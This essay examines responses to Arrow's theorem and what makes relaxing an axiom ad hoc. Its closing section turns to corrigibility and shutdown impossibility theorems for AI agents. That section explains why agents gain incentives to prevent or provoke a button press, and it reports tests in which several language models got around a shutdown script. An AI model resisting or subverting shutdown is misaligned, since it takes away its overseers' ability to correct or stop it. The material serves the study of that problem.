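Weymark describes a trade-off between sharing power widely and ranking as many pairs as possible. With a dictator, a pair can go unranked only if the dictator is indifferent between the two options. If everyone shares power equally, the group ranks only the pairs on which no two people have opposite strict preferences. Like Arrow's result, Weymark's still holds when we know how strongly each person prefers the options, unless we can also compare those strengths between people.

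Whether we call the disagreements ties or gaps often makes no difference when choosing an option. If no individual is indifferent between any options, the same oligarchy leaves the same options unbeaten either way. But under full transitivity, improving one of two tied options breaks the tie, whereas a gap can remain after an improvement. In the example, the group does not rank C against B, and it still does not rank C against A, even though everyone agrees that A is better than B. Some researchers want to give a single AI agent preferences with gaps of this kind.

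Gaps in the group ranking help only if they don't all behave like ties. Holliday and Kelley show this with a condition called negative transitivity, which requires that if *x* is not strictly better than *y*, and *y* is not strictly better than *z*, then *x* is not strictly better than *z*. If an incomplete group ranking always meets this condition, we can relabel every gap as a tie without changing any strict preference, and the result is a complete and transitive ranking. Arrow's theorem then applies, so a method that satisfies IIA and weak Pareto still has a dictator. The oligarchies with more than one member avoid a dictator only because the gap between C and B does not behave like a tie.

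### Ruling out only cycles

We could weaken the requirement further and ask only that the group's strict preferences be acyclic, meaning they never form a loop. Any finite set of options will then include at least one that no other option beats.

Loosening the group ranking this far gives up path independence. Suppose the group prefers A to B and B to C, but is indifferent between A and C. If it considers all three options at once, only A is unbeaten. If it first eliminates B in a vote against A, both A and C are unbeaten in the final round. Someone who accepts Arrow's argument for path independence therefore has a reason not to loosen the ranking this much.

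Ruling out cycles also tends to require vetoes, as the original voting cycle shows. Only person 2 opposes ranking A above B, only person 3 opposes ranking B above C, and only person 1 opposes ranking C above A. Suppose a method satisfies IIA, treats options alike and never counts extra support against an option. If no one had a veto, a single opponent couldn't block any of these rankings, so the group would adopt all three and have a cycle. At least one person must therefore have a veto, and if the method also treats people alike, all three must.

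Andreu Mas-Colell and Hugo Sonnenschein proved a similar theorem in 1972, restated in Ferejohn and Grether's *Some new impossibility theorems* (1977). It drops the requirement to treat options alike but requires positive responsiveness, meaning that if two options are tied and someone changes their mind in favour of one, that option moves ahead. Together with acyclicity, weak Pareto and IIA, this gives somebody a veto over every pair. The unanimity rule is not positively responsive, since one person's change of mind usually leaves the options tied.

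Without positive responsiveness, the veto may cover only some pairs. Blair and Pollak (1982), in *Acyclic Collective Choice Rules*, found that when there are more options than people, somebody can veto a minimum number of pairwise decisions that depends on the number of options and people.

*Acyclic choice and group veto* (1985) extends these results to large electorates, which usually have far more voters than options, by considering groups that can block a decision together. It shows that if we divide the voters into as many groups as there are options, at least one group must have a veto. For instance, if 99 voters choose among three options, then however we divide them into three groups of 33, one group will be able to block any preference that all its members oppose. Blau and Deb's theorem about individual vetoes is a special case of this result.

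This is much less worrying than an individual veto, and a supermajority rule can provide it while treating all voters alike. With *m* options and no individual ties, a group avoids cycles if it ranks one option above another only when more than (*m* − 1)/*m* of the voters do. In a group of a hundred voters, ranking one option above another would take 67 votes if there were three options, 91 if there were ten, and all 100 if there were a hundred. Holliday and Kelley consider these thresholds impractically high for many elections with more than a few options, but lowering them enough to let the group strictly prefer one option to another more often makes cycles possible again.

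So a weaker group ranking can avoid a dictator, but as long as we keep IIA and an unrestricted domain, we have to accept vetoes or high thresholds. Buchanan could accept cycles instead. The group would then need some other way to choose among options that each lose to another, and Arrow's complaint about the chairman would apply if the choice depended on the order of the votes.

### Invisible dictators

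All these results assume finitely many people. In *Arrow's theorem, many agents, and invisible dictators* (1972), Alan Kirman and Dieter Sondermann studied what happens with infinitely many. One reason to study this case is that a continuum of voters, like the one in Maskin's work on the Borda count, can be a convenient model of a very large population.

With infinitely many people, some rules meet all five of Arrow's conditions. But whenever we divide a decisive group in two, one of the parts must still be decisive, as in the second step of Arrow's proof. In a continuum, we can start with the whole population and keep halving the decisive group, which after 20 halvings contains less than a millionth of the population. In a finite population this process would end with one person, the dictator, but here it need never end, so there is no dictator, though there are decisive groups as small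 as we like.

Kirman and Sondermann described these rules using filters. As Weymark explains, a filter is a collection of groups that includes the whole population but not the empty group. It also includes the overlap of any two of its groups, and every group that contains one of its groups. The decisive groups under an oligarchy form a filter because they are exactly the groups that contain all the oligarchs. In an infinite population, a filter's groups can have no member common to all of them. The decisive groups then close in on a point that is not an actual person, which is the invisible dictator.

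This satisfies the wording of non-dictatorship more than it resolves the worry behind it. No one could use such a rule either, because the usual proof that these filters exist relies on the axiom of choice and gives no way to construct one.

### Accepting a dictator

Giving up weak Pareto does not help much either. Suppose we replace it with the weaker requirement that, for any two options *x* and *y*, some profile leads the group to rank *x* above *y*. Holliday and Kelley cite a theorem by Yasusuke Murakami and Robert Wilson showing that Arrow's remaining conditions then imply that there is either a dictator or an inverse dictator, a person whose strict preferences the group always reverses.

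The remaining option is to accept a dictator, which is more reasonable if we choose the dictator by lot. Under random dictatorship, everyone submits a ranking and the group adopts one drawn at random. Arrow's framework does not cover this procedure, because the same individual rankings can lead to different group rankings. But the procedure treats people equally, respects unanimous preferences and always produces a consistent ranking. It also satisfies a version of IIA, since the chance that *x* finishes above *y* equals the share of people who prefer *x* to *y*.

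Nobody can gain by lying either, because a ballot matters only if it is drawn, and then the voter wants it to be accurate. In 1977 Gibbard showed that with at least three options and strict preferences, random dictatorship is the only kind of lottery that always protects against strategic voting and never selects an option when there is another that everyone prefers. Voters need not have equal chances of being drawn.

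The drawback is that an unpopular choice can win. If 99 people want A and one wants B, the group chooses B one time in a hundred. The procedure also never selects a compromise that is nobody's first choice. If half the people rank the options ACB and the other half rank them BCA, C never wins, even if everyone thinks it is nearly as good as their favourite.

Serial dictatorship is more common in practice, especially for dividing things up. Suppose three students must divide three rooms. The first student chooses a room, the second chooses one of the remaining two, and the third takes the last. If we treat each of the six possible assignments as an option, the first student is a dictator in Arrow's sense. But if students care only about their own rooms, the first student is indifferent between the two assignments that remain, so the second student can choose between them.

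No student can gain by lying, since each one takes the best room left. The result is also efficient, meaning that we can't make one student better off without making another worse off. In any other assignment, the earliest student whose room changes is worse off, because that student could have chosen the new room but preferred a different one.

Choosing in order is still unfair to whoever goes last, although drawing the order at random gives everyone the same chance. It also ignores how much each person needs what they choose. The first student may take a room they only slightly prefer, even if it is the only one the third student can reach in a wheelchair.

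### Putting one criterion first

A dictator is easier to accept when the "voters" are criteria. In 1954 Kenneth May applied Arrow's framework to one person weighing several criteria. Experiments had found that people's preferences often form cycles when researchers ask about each pair of options separately. May suggested that people choose whichever option is better on more criteria, which can produce a cycle just as majority voting can. This weakens Buchanan's contrast between groups and individuals, because one person with several criteria can have the same problem as a committee.

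Strict priority removes the cycles. An emergency department might see the most urgent patients first and use waiting time only to break ties. The overall ranking is complete and transitive, and it satisfies IIA and weak Pareto. Urgency is a dictator in Arrow's sense, but this is not unfair, because waiting time is not a person with a right to an equal say. Proposals for AI agents that rank safety goals above all others have the same structure.

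The main drawback is that the smallest difference on the first criterion outweighs any difference on the rest. How much this matters depends on how finely we measure the first criterion. If staff sort patients into five levels of urgency, many will tie, and waiting time will often decide who is seen first. If they score urgency to three decimal places, ties will be rare, and someone could wait all day behind a series of patients who are very slightly more urgent.

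Strict priority may also be unnecessary. The philosopher Susan Hurley argued that Arrow's theorem does not apply to moral criteria, partly because a criterion, unlike a person, can rank a given set of options in only one way, so we have no reason to require a method that works for every possible profile. However, some related impossibility theorems need only one profile. They replace IIA with the requirement that, within that profile, the method treat any two pairs of options alike if the criteria rank them in the same pattern. Someone who wants to avoid strict priority would then have to reject that requirement, for example because one pair involves a much larger difference than the other.

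### Dictators without power

Under Arrow's definition, a dictator is someone whose strict preferences the group always shares, whether or not he causes the group to have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Zelig, a man who has no preferences of his own and takes on those of whoever is nearest. Zelig sits on a committee of three that decides by majority vote. The person closest to him always shares his preferences, so the two of them form a majority and he always wins. He is therefore a dictator in Arrow's sense, although he only follows other people and the committee is democratic.

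Aanund Hylland also pointed out that in theories that consider only one profile, a "dictator" may be someone who happened to be on the winning side of every issue, which can occur in any fair vote.

These cases depend on limiting which preferences can occur. With an unrestricted domain, there are some profiles in which the dictator disagrees with everyone else and still gets his or her way. Zelig's committee has no such profiles, because somebody else always agrees with him.

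## When is giving up an axiom principled rather than ad hoc?

Every response to Arrow's theorem blocks the proof somewhere, so blocking the proof is no reason to prefer one response to another. Relaxing a condition is ad hoc if the only reason to do it is that it blocks the proof. To apply this definition, we need to know what other reasons could support relaxing a condition. Philosophers of science have had a similar debate about how scientists may change a theory when an experiment contradicts it.

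### Saving a theory from an experiment

Suppose a theory holds that all bread nourishes. In August 1951, at least five people in the French village of Pont-Saint-Esprit died after eating bread. We could save the theory by changing it to "all bread nourishes, except the bread in Pont-Saint-Esprit in August 1951". *The Magic of Ad Hoc Solutions* (Smid, 2022) treats this as a clear case of an ad hoc change.

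Karl Popper objected to ad hoc changes to a theory because we cannot test them independently of the observation that prompted them. Imre Lakatos distinguished three faults. A change may predict nothing new, its new predictions may be unconfirmed, or it may not fit the research programme's own plan for developing its theories.

Testability turned out to be a poor guide to whether a hypothesis is ad hoc. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance that physicists thought carried light, and found no effect. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz separately proposed that objects shrink in their direction of travel by just enough to hide the effect. Lorentz admitted that inventing a special hypothesis for each new result was "somewhat artificial". But the hypothesis made a new prediction, which a later experiment refuted, so it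 was both testable and ad hoc.

Testable content is also easy to add to a hypothesis. Votsis (2016), in *Ad Hoc Hypotheses and the Monsters Within*, imagines someone who explains lightning by the anger of Zeus. If we add a statement about how fast objects fall to this explanation, the combined hypothesis makes testable predictions, but it explains lightning no better than before.

The discovery of Neptune shows the opposite. In 1845–46 John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier explained irregularities in the orbit of Uranus by proposing an unseen planet. The proposal saved Newton's theory, and at first there was no other evidence for the planet. Yet historians have found no sign that astronomers thought the proposal ad hoc, even before anyone had seen the planet.

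In 1975 Jarrett Leplin proposed a more detailed analysis, in which an ad hoc hypothesis has no evidence beyond the experiment that conflicted with the theory, no other use and no support from other theories. The theory it saves must also have other problems, connected so that a satisfactory solution to one would help solve the rest. This last requirement seems too strong, because a repair to a theory with only one problem could then never be ad hoc.

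In *A coherentist conception of ad hoc hypotheses*, Schindler defines a hypothesis that saves a theory from contrary data as ad hoc if neither the theory nor accepted background knowledge gives us a good reason to believe it. Newton's theory gave astronomers a good reason to expect another planet, given how Uranus moved, but the ether theory gave Lorentz no good reason to think that the forces holding matter together change with motion as electric forces do.

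Schindler's account also explains a complaint that Copernicus made about Ptolemy's astronomy. Mercury and Venus never appear far from the sun. Ptolemy's followers accounted for this by stipulating that the centres of two circles must stay on the line between the Earth and the sun, though nothing else in their system required it. In Copernicus's system, the two planets always appear near the sun because they orbit inside the Earth's own orbit.

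### Paradoxes and counterexamples

Schindler's definition covers conflicts with data, but Arrow's theorem is a conflict between requirements. Smid argues that "ad hoc" means the same thing in both cases. He calls a solution ad hoc if it does not explain how the problem arose or has no good explanation itself, when it is reasonable to demand these explanations.

One of his examples comes from set theory. Mathematicians once assumed that every description defines a set, until Bertrand Russell considered the set of all sets that are not members of themselves. This set is a member of itself if and only if it is not. Making an exception for descriptions that lead to a contradiction would block all such paradoxes, but it would still be ad hoc, because it doesn't explain why those descriptions fail. A better answer is that sets form in stages, each set from sets that already exist. Russell's set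 would have to draw on sets that do not exist yet.

The philosopher Igor Douven gave a criterion for a similar dispute about the principle that every truth is knowable, which leads to a paradox. By his criterion, a restriction on the principle is not ad hoc if we have a reason for it other than that it solves the paradox, and this reason concerns one of the concepts in the principle, such as truth or knowledge.

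In *Proofs and Refutations*, Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples, using a dialogue about Euler's formula that corners minus edges plus faces equals 2 for solids with flat faces. A cube has 8 − 12 + 6 = 2, but a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside has 16 − 24 + 12 = 4. One character redefines "polyhedron" to exclude the hollow cube, which Lakatos called monster-barring. This protects the formula, but the next counterexample will need another redefinition.

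Lakatos thought it better to find the step in the proof that fails. A well-known proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat. This works for an ordinary cube but not for the hollow one, whose inner surface is separate from the outer one. We can therefore build the hidden assumption into the theorem and claim the formula only for solids that we can flatten this way and whose faces have no holes.

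Both approaches are possible with Arrow's theorem. Saying that majority rule works except when it produces a cycle is monster-barring. Sen's value restriction is closer to the method Lakatos preferred, because it identifies the pattern of rankings that makes a cycle possible and assumes this pattern is absent. But value restriction gives us no reason to think real voters satisfy it. A condition taken from a proof can show where an impossibility result stops applying, but we need separate grounds for thinking the result doesn't apply to our own case.

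### No-go theorems in physics

Physicists call their impossibility results no-go theorems. In the 1960s they hoped to combine the symmetries of space and time with internal symmetries, which relate different kinds of particles. In 1964 William McGlinn proved that, under certain assumptions, the two kinds of symmetry can coexist only if neither affects the other. Others found his assumptions too strong, but Lochlainn O'Raifeartaigh weakened them in 1965 and found the remaining ways to combine the symmetries physically unreasonable. A more general theorem by Sidney Coleman and Jeffrey Mandula in 1967 ended most work on the problem.

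In the early 1970s three groups combined the symmetries anyway, in what physicists now call supersymmetry. The theorems had all assumed that a structure called a Lie algebra represents the symmetries, but the new theories used a more general structure. None of the groups was trying to escape the theorem, and their first papers did not mention it.

Dardashti (2021), in *No-Go Theorems*, concludes that a no-go theorem does not determine which of its assumptions to give up. It shows a contradiction between a goal, some physical assumptions, and the mathematics and framework that represent them, and any of these could be at fault. He recommends treating one at first as a "go theorem", a list of directions to explore. Researchers can overlook an assumption that is part of the framework, as they did with Lie algebras. Arrow's restriction to rankings is similarly easy to miss.

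Together with the record of responses to Arrow, these discussions suggest five tests for a relaxation.

### Is there a separate reason to doubt the condition?

Fleurbaey objects to IIA because it stops a group from taking envy into account. This objection passes the test, because someone who had never heard of Arrow's theorem could still think that envy matters. It also meets a version of Douven's criterion, because it concerns what a fair group ranking should depend on, which is the subject of IIA.

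Assuming an infinite population is ad hoc, because nobody has any reason, apart from avoiding Arrow's theorem, to think that a committee or an electorate has infinitely many members. Treating a large population as infinite is reasonable only when the results are nearly true of large finite groups, and the result that Arrow's conditions are compatible is false of every finite group.

Barberà and colleagues ask for the same kind of support for limits on which preferences can occur. They think it is important to look for reasons to use each restriction other than that such restrictions "work".

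### Does the relaxation remove the difficulty or move it?

Comparing people's well-being removes Arrow's difficulty. We still have to choose between rules such as the utilitarian sum and maximin, but that moral disagreement existed before the theorem.

Allowing ties to be intransitive only replaces Arrow's dictator with an oligarchy. To tell a principled relaxation from an ad hoc one, we can ask whether the objection to the original result also applies to the new one. People object to a dictator because everyone else's preferences count for nothing against one person's. Under a small oligarchy, most people's preferences still count for nothing against those of a few, so the objection still applies.

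A relaxation can be well justified on separate grounds and still fail here. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that weak Pareto, which seems almost beyond dispute, conflicts with the idea that some matters are each person's own business. Sen showed this in 1970 with an example of a prude, a lewd man and one copy of a scandalous novel. The prude most wants nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man most wants the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than leave it unread.

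If each man decides about his own reading, "nobody reads the book" ranks above "the prude reads it", and "the lewd man reads it" ranks above "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the lewd man reading it, so weak Pareto ranks "the prude reads it" above "the lewd man reads it", which completes a cycle.

This is a serious reason to doubt weak Pareto, but dropping the condition still leaves a dictator or an inverse dictator, as long as any option can finish above any other. Holliday and Kelley add that dropping this requirement too helps little, because the options then fall into classes whose order nobody's preferences can affect, and within each class there is still a dictator or an inverse dictator.

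### Does it hold where people will use the rule?

A relaxation may depend on a factual assumption that is only roughly true, so we also need to know how much harm small departures from it do. Single-peakedness tolerates small departures well when the options really do lie on one line. Suppose that an odd number of voters have single-peaked preferences along that line, and that each option beats every option below it in the majority ranking by more than ten votes. If ten more people vote and none of them has single-peaked preferences, they can change each margin by at most ten, so every majority result stands and there is still no cycle.

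It does worse when there are several dimensions. Suppose that three residents have these favourite plans, in millions:

| | Parks | Roads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resident 1 | 5 | 10 |
| Resident 2 | 15 | 10 |
| Resident 3 | 10 | 10.1 |

The three favourites lie almost on a line, but they still form a triangle, so every plan loses to some other plan. A single vote can do little harm here, because a plan that beats resident 3's favourite must be closer to both of the other favourites, and all such plans lie within 0.2 million of resident 3's. If resident 3 instead wants 15 million for roads, a winning plan can be almost 10 million away. The guarantee fails as soon as the favourites are not exactly on a line, and the possible damage from a single vote grows as they move further from it. Even in the first case, a chairman who can hold a long series of votes may be able to lead the group much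 further away.

### Does its defender state the price?

Holliday and Kelley acknowledge that, under their model, the group may be unable to rank some pairs of options and a candidate's withdrawal can change who wins. They defend both consequences, so a critic knows what to object to.

Someone who recommends majority rule because cycles are rare may be giving up IIA, even if they seem to be giving up only an unrestricted domain. Holliday and Kelley note that no democracy can write into its constitution that it will reject all the votes if the ballots fail some mathematical condition. It therefore needs a second procedure for cycles, and adding one may violate IIA.

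### Does it yield results that nobody designed it to yield?

Single-peakedness is the best example of a relaxation that proved useful beyond its original purpose. Black used it to study committees, and it later made it possible to prevent strategic voting. Barberà and colleagues describe further results. In 1982 Gabrielle Demange extended the condition from a line to a branching tree and found that majority voting still has a winner. In 2013 Shurojit Chatterji, Remzi Sanver and Arunava Sen started from the problem of strategic voting and proved something close to the converse, that preventing it requires a similar condition. They showed that, for a wide class of preference domains, voting rules that treat people alike, use only their favourites, respect unanimity and never reward lying exist only if preferences satisfy a weak form of single-peakedness on a tree.

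Allowing intransitive ties has also led to many interesting theorems, but most of them describe oligarchies and vetoes, and so count against the relaxation.

It can be hard to say what a condition's author intended. Votsis raises this problem for the philosopher Elie Zahar, who counted a prediction as new if the theory's author had not been trying to explain it. Two scientists might reach the same hypothesis when only one of them was trying to explain a certain fact, and the hypothesis would then be ad hoc for that scientist but not for the other. To avoid this, we can ask whether the relaxation, whatever its author intended, helps with a problem other than the one the theorem poses.

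### Grading the responses to Arrow

| Response | Separate reason | Removes difficulty | Holds in use | Price stated | Unplanned results | Main reason for the grades |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single-peaked preferences | Good | Good | Good on one line, poor in several dimensions | Fair | Good | Black's reasons were older than the theorem, but many choices have several dimensions |
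| Comparing well-being | Good | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Officials can often compare how badly off people are, but ballots do not show it |
| Grades | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | Arrow's problem returns if voters mean very different things by "good" |
| Modified IIA and the Borda count | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Fair | A third option can show strength of preference, but voters can fake this |
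| Advantage-standard model | Good | Fair | Good | Good | Fair | It covers every profile without a dictator, but leaves some pairs unranked |
| Intransitive ties | Good | Poor | Fair | Good | Poor | An oligarchy replaces the dictator |
| Ruling out only cycles | Fair | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | It leads to vetoes or very high thresholds |
| Dropping weak Pareto | Good | Poor | Poor | Good | Poor | There is still a dictator or an inverse dictator |
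| Infinite population | Poor | Poor | Poor | Good | Fair | Real groups are finite |
| Random dictatorship | Good | Fair | Fair | Good | Good | Lots are fair and remove the incentive to lie, but an unpopular option can win |

Some of these grades are debatable. The Borda count would do better in a club whose members vote honestly, and random dictatorship would do worse in a national election. Nearly every response gets a good grade for having clearly stated drawbacks, but this is because theorists have spent seventy years proving what the drawbacks of most responses are. The first people to propose a relaxation usually know much less about its drawbacks.

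### Three objections

An engineer might say that a solution only has to work. Impossibility theorems often concern cases that do not matter in practice. Arbital's *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant* gives the example that no general method can tell whether any program will eventually stop, but we can still choose programs that do. In a 1989 paper that aphyr quotes in *Impossibility proofs*, the computer scientist Nancy Lynch thought that most developers keep trying after someone proves their aim impossible, and that this need not be stubbornness, because they may have "some flexibility in their goals".

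This is a good reason not to give up when we meet a theorem, but an engineer also needs to know whether a solution will work in untried cases. The bread theory with an exception for Pont-Saint-Esprit fits all the known cases, but it doesn't help us predict where bread will be poisonous next. If the cause was ergot, a poisonous fungus that grows on grain, we know which other loaves to avoid. Similarly, a reason for relaxing an axiom that is separate from the need to escape the theorem helps us predict where the solution will work. Trial and error may be enough when failures do little harm, but not when a single failure would be disastrous.

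Ad hoc solutions can still be useful for a time. Max Planck's only reason for introducing the idea that energy comes in fixed amounts was to fit measurements of radiation from hot objects. Physicists then worked for decades to find a theory that explained the idea. Schindler concludes that an ad hoc hypothesis is acceptable when no other is available.

Another objection is that these judgments rely on hindsight. Hunt (2012), in *On Ad Hoc Hypotheses*, argues that scientists call a hypothesis ad hoc based on their aesthetic sense, and that later data can reverse the verdict, which makes the term meaningless. The objection is partly right about unplanned results, since nobody in 1948 could have known that single-peakedness would help with strategic voting. A new relaxation can therefore be judged only provisionally on whether it produces such results.

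We can look for a separate reason to relax an axiom as soon as someone proposes it, and later success does not always change whether we find one. Physicists had called the Higgs mechanism, which gives particles their mass, ad hoc partly because the theory does not determine many of the numbers it needs. The discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012 showed that the mechanism was real, but Schindler argues that it did not answer this complaint, because physicists still have to take those numbers from experiments.

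The tests can apply to Arrow's conditions even though these are value judgments, which no experiment can refute. We can examine a value judgment by looking at what it requires in particular cases. For example, someone may accept IIA in the abstract and then reject it after considering Ann and Bob's fruit. Some of the tests are also partly factual, such as whether voters' preferences fit a line. Even mathematicians sometimes judge axioms by their consequences. The philosopher Penelope Maddy defends the axioms of set theory on the grounds that they are simple, powerful and, as far as we know, consistent.

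People with different values can apply these tests and still disagree. Someone who cares only about avoiding envy and someone who cares only about preventing manipulation may give up different conditions, both for principled reasons. Dardashti makes a similar point about physicists, who may draw different conclusions from the same theorem because they have different reasons for pursuing the goal it rules out.

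### When the tests disagree

A relaxation can be principled and still fail. Independent reasons for it, and results it was not designed to produce, are evidence that it is not ad hoc. To succeed, it must also remove the difficulty and hold up in use. For example, Arrow's argument about path independence is a good reason to let ties be intransitive, but that change is too small to avoid an oligarchy.

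An assumption that removes the difficulty may also fail to hold in practice. If people care only about the size of their own slice of pie, Arrow's problem disappears. But the assumption works because it is so narrow, and the problem can return if there is also a bottle of wine to divide. A broader assumption would cover more decisions, but it might leave enough disagreement for the theorem to apply.

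We cannot settle these conflicts by counting good as 2, fair as 1 and poor as 0 and adding up the grades, because we would have to assume that the step from poor to fair is as large as the step from fair to good, and that all the tests matter equally. If we use only the order in which each test ranks the responses, the tests are like voters, and combining them raises Arrow's problem again. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar debate about choosing between scientific theories. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that Arrow's theorem threatens the rationality of choosing by several criteria, such as simplicity and fit to the data, but Morreau has given a reason to think that the theorem does not apply.

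How much each test matters depends on the decision. A club voting on its meeting room's temperature can rely on single-peakedness, because its members probably see the choice as one about temperature, and if a cycle occurs they can leave the heating as it is. A constitution has to cover elections whose candidates and issues nobody can foresee, so a rule that works only for some profiles is much less suitable, however good the reasons for it.

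## What do the impossibility theorems about shutting down AI agents prove?

The theorems about AI agents are much younger than Arrow's. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, asked whether anyone could build a powerful agent that has no incentive to resist correction. They call an agent corrigible if it does at least four things:

- It tolerates, and preferably assists, its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off.
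- It does not try to manipulate or deceive them.
- It tends to repair safety measures such as shutdown buttons when they break, or at least reports the damage.
- It preserves the programmers' ability to correct it and shut it down, even as it modifies itself or builds new agents.

Soares and colleagues want to find preferences that give an agent no reason to deceive people or block its shutdown button. The obvious alternative is to penalise those actions, but they argue that an agent with something to gain from deception will then look for methods the penalty's definition doesn't cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

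### Five requirements for a shutdown button

To make the problem manageable, they studied an agent with a shutdown button. They did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real agents, but turning an agent off is a simple kind of correction and makes a good test case. Their agent maximises expected utility, which means that it multiplies the utility of each possible result by its probability, adds these up and picks the action with the highest total. The programmers have a utility function for its ordinary work, but they don't fully trust it, so they want to combine it with a reward for shutting down. The combined function should meet five requirements:

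1. The agent has an incentive to shut down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent anyone from pressing the button.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
4. It has an incentive to build other agents only insofar as those agents also obey shutdown commands.
5. Otherwise, it maximises the utility function for its ordinary work.

It is hard to avoid one kind of interference without encouraging the other. Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 if it finishes its work, or *s* if someone presses the button first and it shuts down. It thinks there is a 50 per cent chance of a press. With some effort, which reduces the value of its work to 9, it can lower that chance to 10 per cent or raise it to 90 per cent.

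| Action | Expected utility | If *s* = 5 | If *s* = 10 | If *s* = 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Make a press less likely | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*s* | 8.6 | 9.1 | 9.6 |
| Leave the button alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*s* | 7.5 | 10 | 12.5 |
| Make a press more likely | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*s* | 5.4 | 9.9 | 14.4 |

The agent resists shutdown if *s* is below 7.75 and seeks it if *s* is above 10.25. If the penalty for interfering is only 0.1 instead of 1, the safe range shrinks to between about 9.78 and 10.03. Soares and colleagues prove in general that a low enough reward for shutdown makes it worth preventing a button press, and that a high enough reward makes it worth causing one. An agent that seeks shutdown can also be dangerous, because it might do harm to make its programmers press the button.

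In this example, the programmers could set *s* to 10. But if the agent then won a lottery, it could achieve more by staying on and would again have a reason to resist shutdown. Utility indifference, a proposal that continually adjusts the reward so that shutting down and staying on are worth the same to the agent, also has problems.

Building only obedient agents can also conflict with otherwise maximising the value of the work. Suppose an agent runs a building site and writes the software that controls the machinery. Making the machines obey the shutdown button takes extra time, and it is unclear how much the agent should spend. An agent that put preserving its shutdown behaviour above everything else might waste resources by repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

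Soares and colleagues knew of no utility function that met all five requirements, and researchers still use the list to judge proposals. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025), for example, presents a method that meets every requirement except the one about building other agents, which it needs an extension to meet.

### A narrower problem

These results cover only agents that maximise expected utility, so perhaps a different kind of agent could avoid the difficulty. Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves three theorems that cover a wider range of agents but address a narrower problem. He wants an agent that shuts down when someone presses the button, does not try to prevent or cause a press, and otherwise pursues goals competently. He does not require it to repair the button, accept other changes or build only obedient successors.

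Thornley is concerned with agents that know about the shutdown button and can interfere with it. Some agents, such as Google DeepMind's game-playing system MuZero, pose no problem because they don't know they can be turned off and couldn't prevent it.

Some language models already interfere with shutdown in tests. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a list of maths problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 got round the script and kept answering questions 88 to 95 per cent of the time. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced this to 2 per cent or less for the two OpenAI models, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4.

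The experiment does not show whether these models meet the conditions of Thornley's theorems. The theorems identify preferences that would give any agent a reason to interfere. An agent can count as having a preference simply by acting as if it had one.

### The First Theorem: preferences lead to interference

A trajectory is a whole sequence of states and actions, ending when the agent shuts down or its task ends. A lottery is a set of possible trajectories with the probabilities that the agent gives them. Thornley considers a state in which the agent has three options:

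- Prevent: try to stop anyone from pressing the button.
- Leave: do nothing to the button.
- Cause: try to get the button pressed.

Suppose the agent thinks the chance that the shutdown button will be pressed is 10 per cent if it chooses Prevent, 50 per cent if it chooses Leave and 90 per cent if it chooses Cause. If the button is pressed, the agent shuts down immediately. Otherwise, it carries on. Its choice affects nothing else.

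This last restriction is important because an agent that works well also makes people less likely to want to shut it down, and nobody would call that interference. Here, the agent can only change the chance of a press.

The First Theorem has six conditions:

- Option Set Independence: the agent's preference between two lotteries does not depend on what else is available.
- Backward Induction: the agent predicts what it would choose or receive at the next step, and uses these predictions to evaluate its present actions.
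- Indifference to Attempted Button Manipulation: the agent is indifferent between trajectories that differ only in whether it chose Prevent, Leave or Cause.
- Indifference between Indifference-Shifted Lotteries: if the agent is indifferent between two prospects within a lottery, it does not mind if some probability moves from one to the other.
- Transitivity: the same condition as Arrow's, applied to the agent's preferences between lotteries.
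- Better Chances: the agent prefers X to Y exactly when it prefers a higher chance of getting X instead of Y to a lower one.

Let U be the lottery that the agent expects if nobody presses the button, and P the lottery it expects if someone does. The theorem is that an agent that meets these conditions reliably chooses Prevent if it prefers U to P, and Cause if it prefers P to U.

The proof first has to account for three versions of U and three of P, one for each action (Prevent, Leave and Cause). The versions of each differ only in which action the agent chose, so the two indifference conditions make the agent indifferent between them. Transitivity then extends any preference between one version of U and one version of P to every other such pair.

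By Backward Induction, the agent treats Prevent as a 90 per cent chance of U, Leave as a 50 per cent chance and Cause as a 10 per cent chance, with P otherwise. If it prefers U to P, Better Chances implies that it prefers Prevent to both alternatives. Thornley assumes that an agent never chooses an action when it strictly prefers another available one, so this agent chooses Prevent. If it instead prefers P to U, the same reasoning implies that it chooses Cause.

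The theorem does not show that an agent will have a preference between U and P. If the agent has none, the same conditions imply that it also has no preference among the three actions. It then has no reason to interfere, although the theorem does not rule out its choosing Prevent at random. Thorstad argues that the theorem also needs further assumptions to support fears of a catastrophe.

### The Second Theorem: preferences are hard to avoid

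We might therefore try to build an agent that never has a preference about whether someone presses its shutdown button. The Second Theorem shows why this is difficult if the agent satisfies Option Set Independence, transitivity and completeness. If such an agent has no preference between two lotteries, X and Y, then it ranks anything better than X above Y and anything worse than X below Y.

The reason is the difference between ties and gaps, which also arose with group rankings. Completeness rules out gaps, so X and Y must be tied. Under transitivity, improving one of two tied options breaks the tie. Thornley takes this consequence of transitivity from a lemma in Sen's *Collective Choice and Social Welfare*, so part of the proof comes directly from social choice theory.

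His example is an agent trained to discover facts. It might discover from 0 to 5 facts in either a short or a long trajectory. To be useful, it should prefer more facts to fewer, at least when comparing trajectories of the same length.

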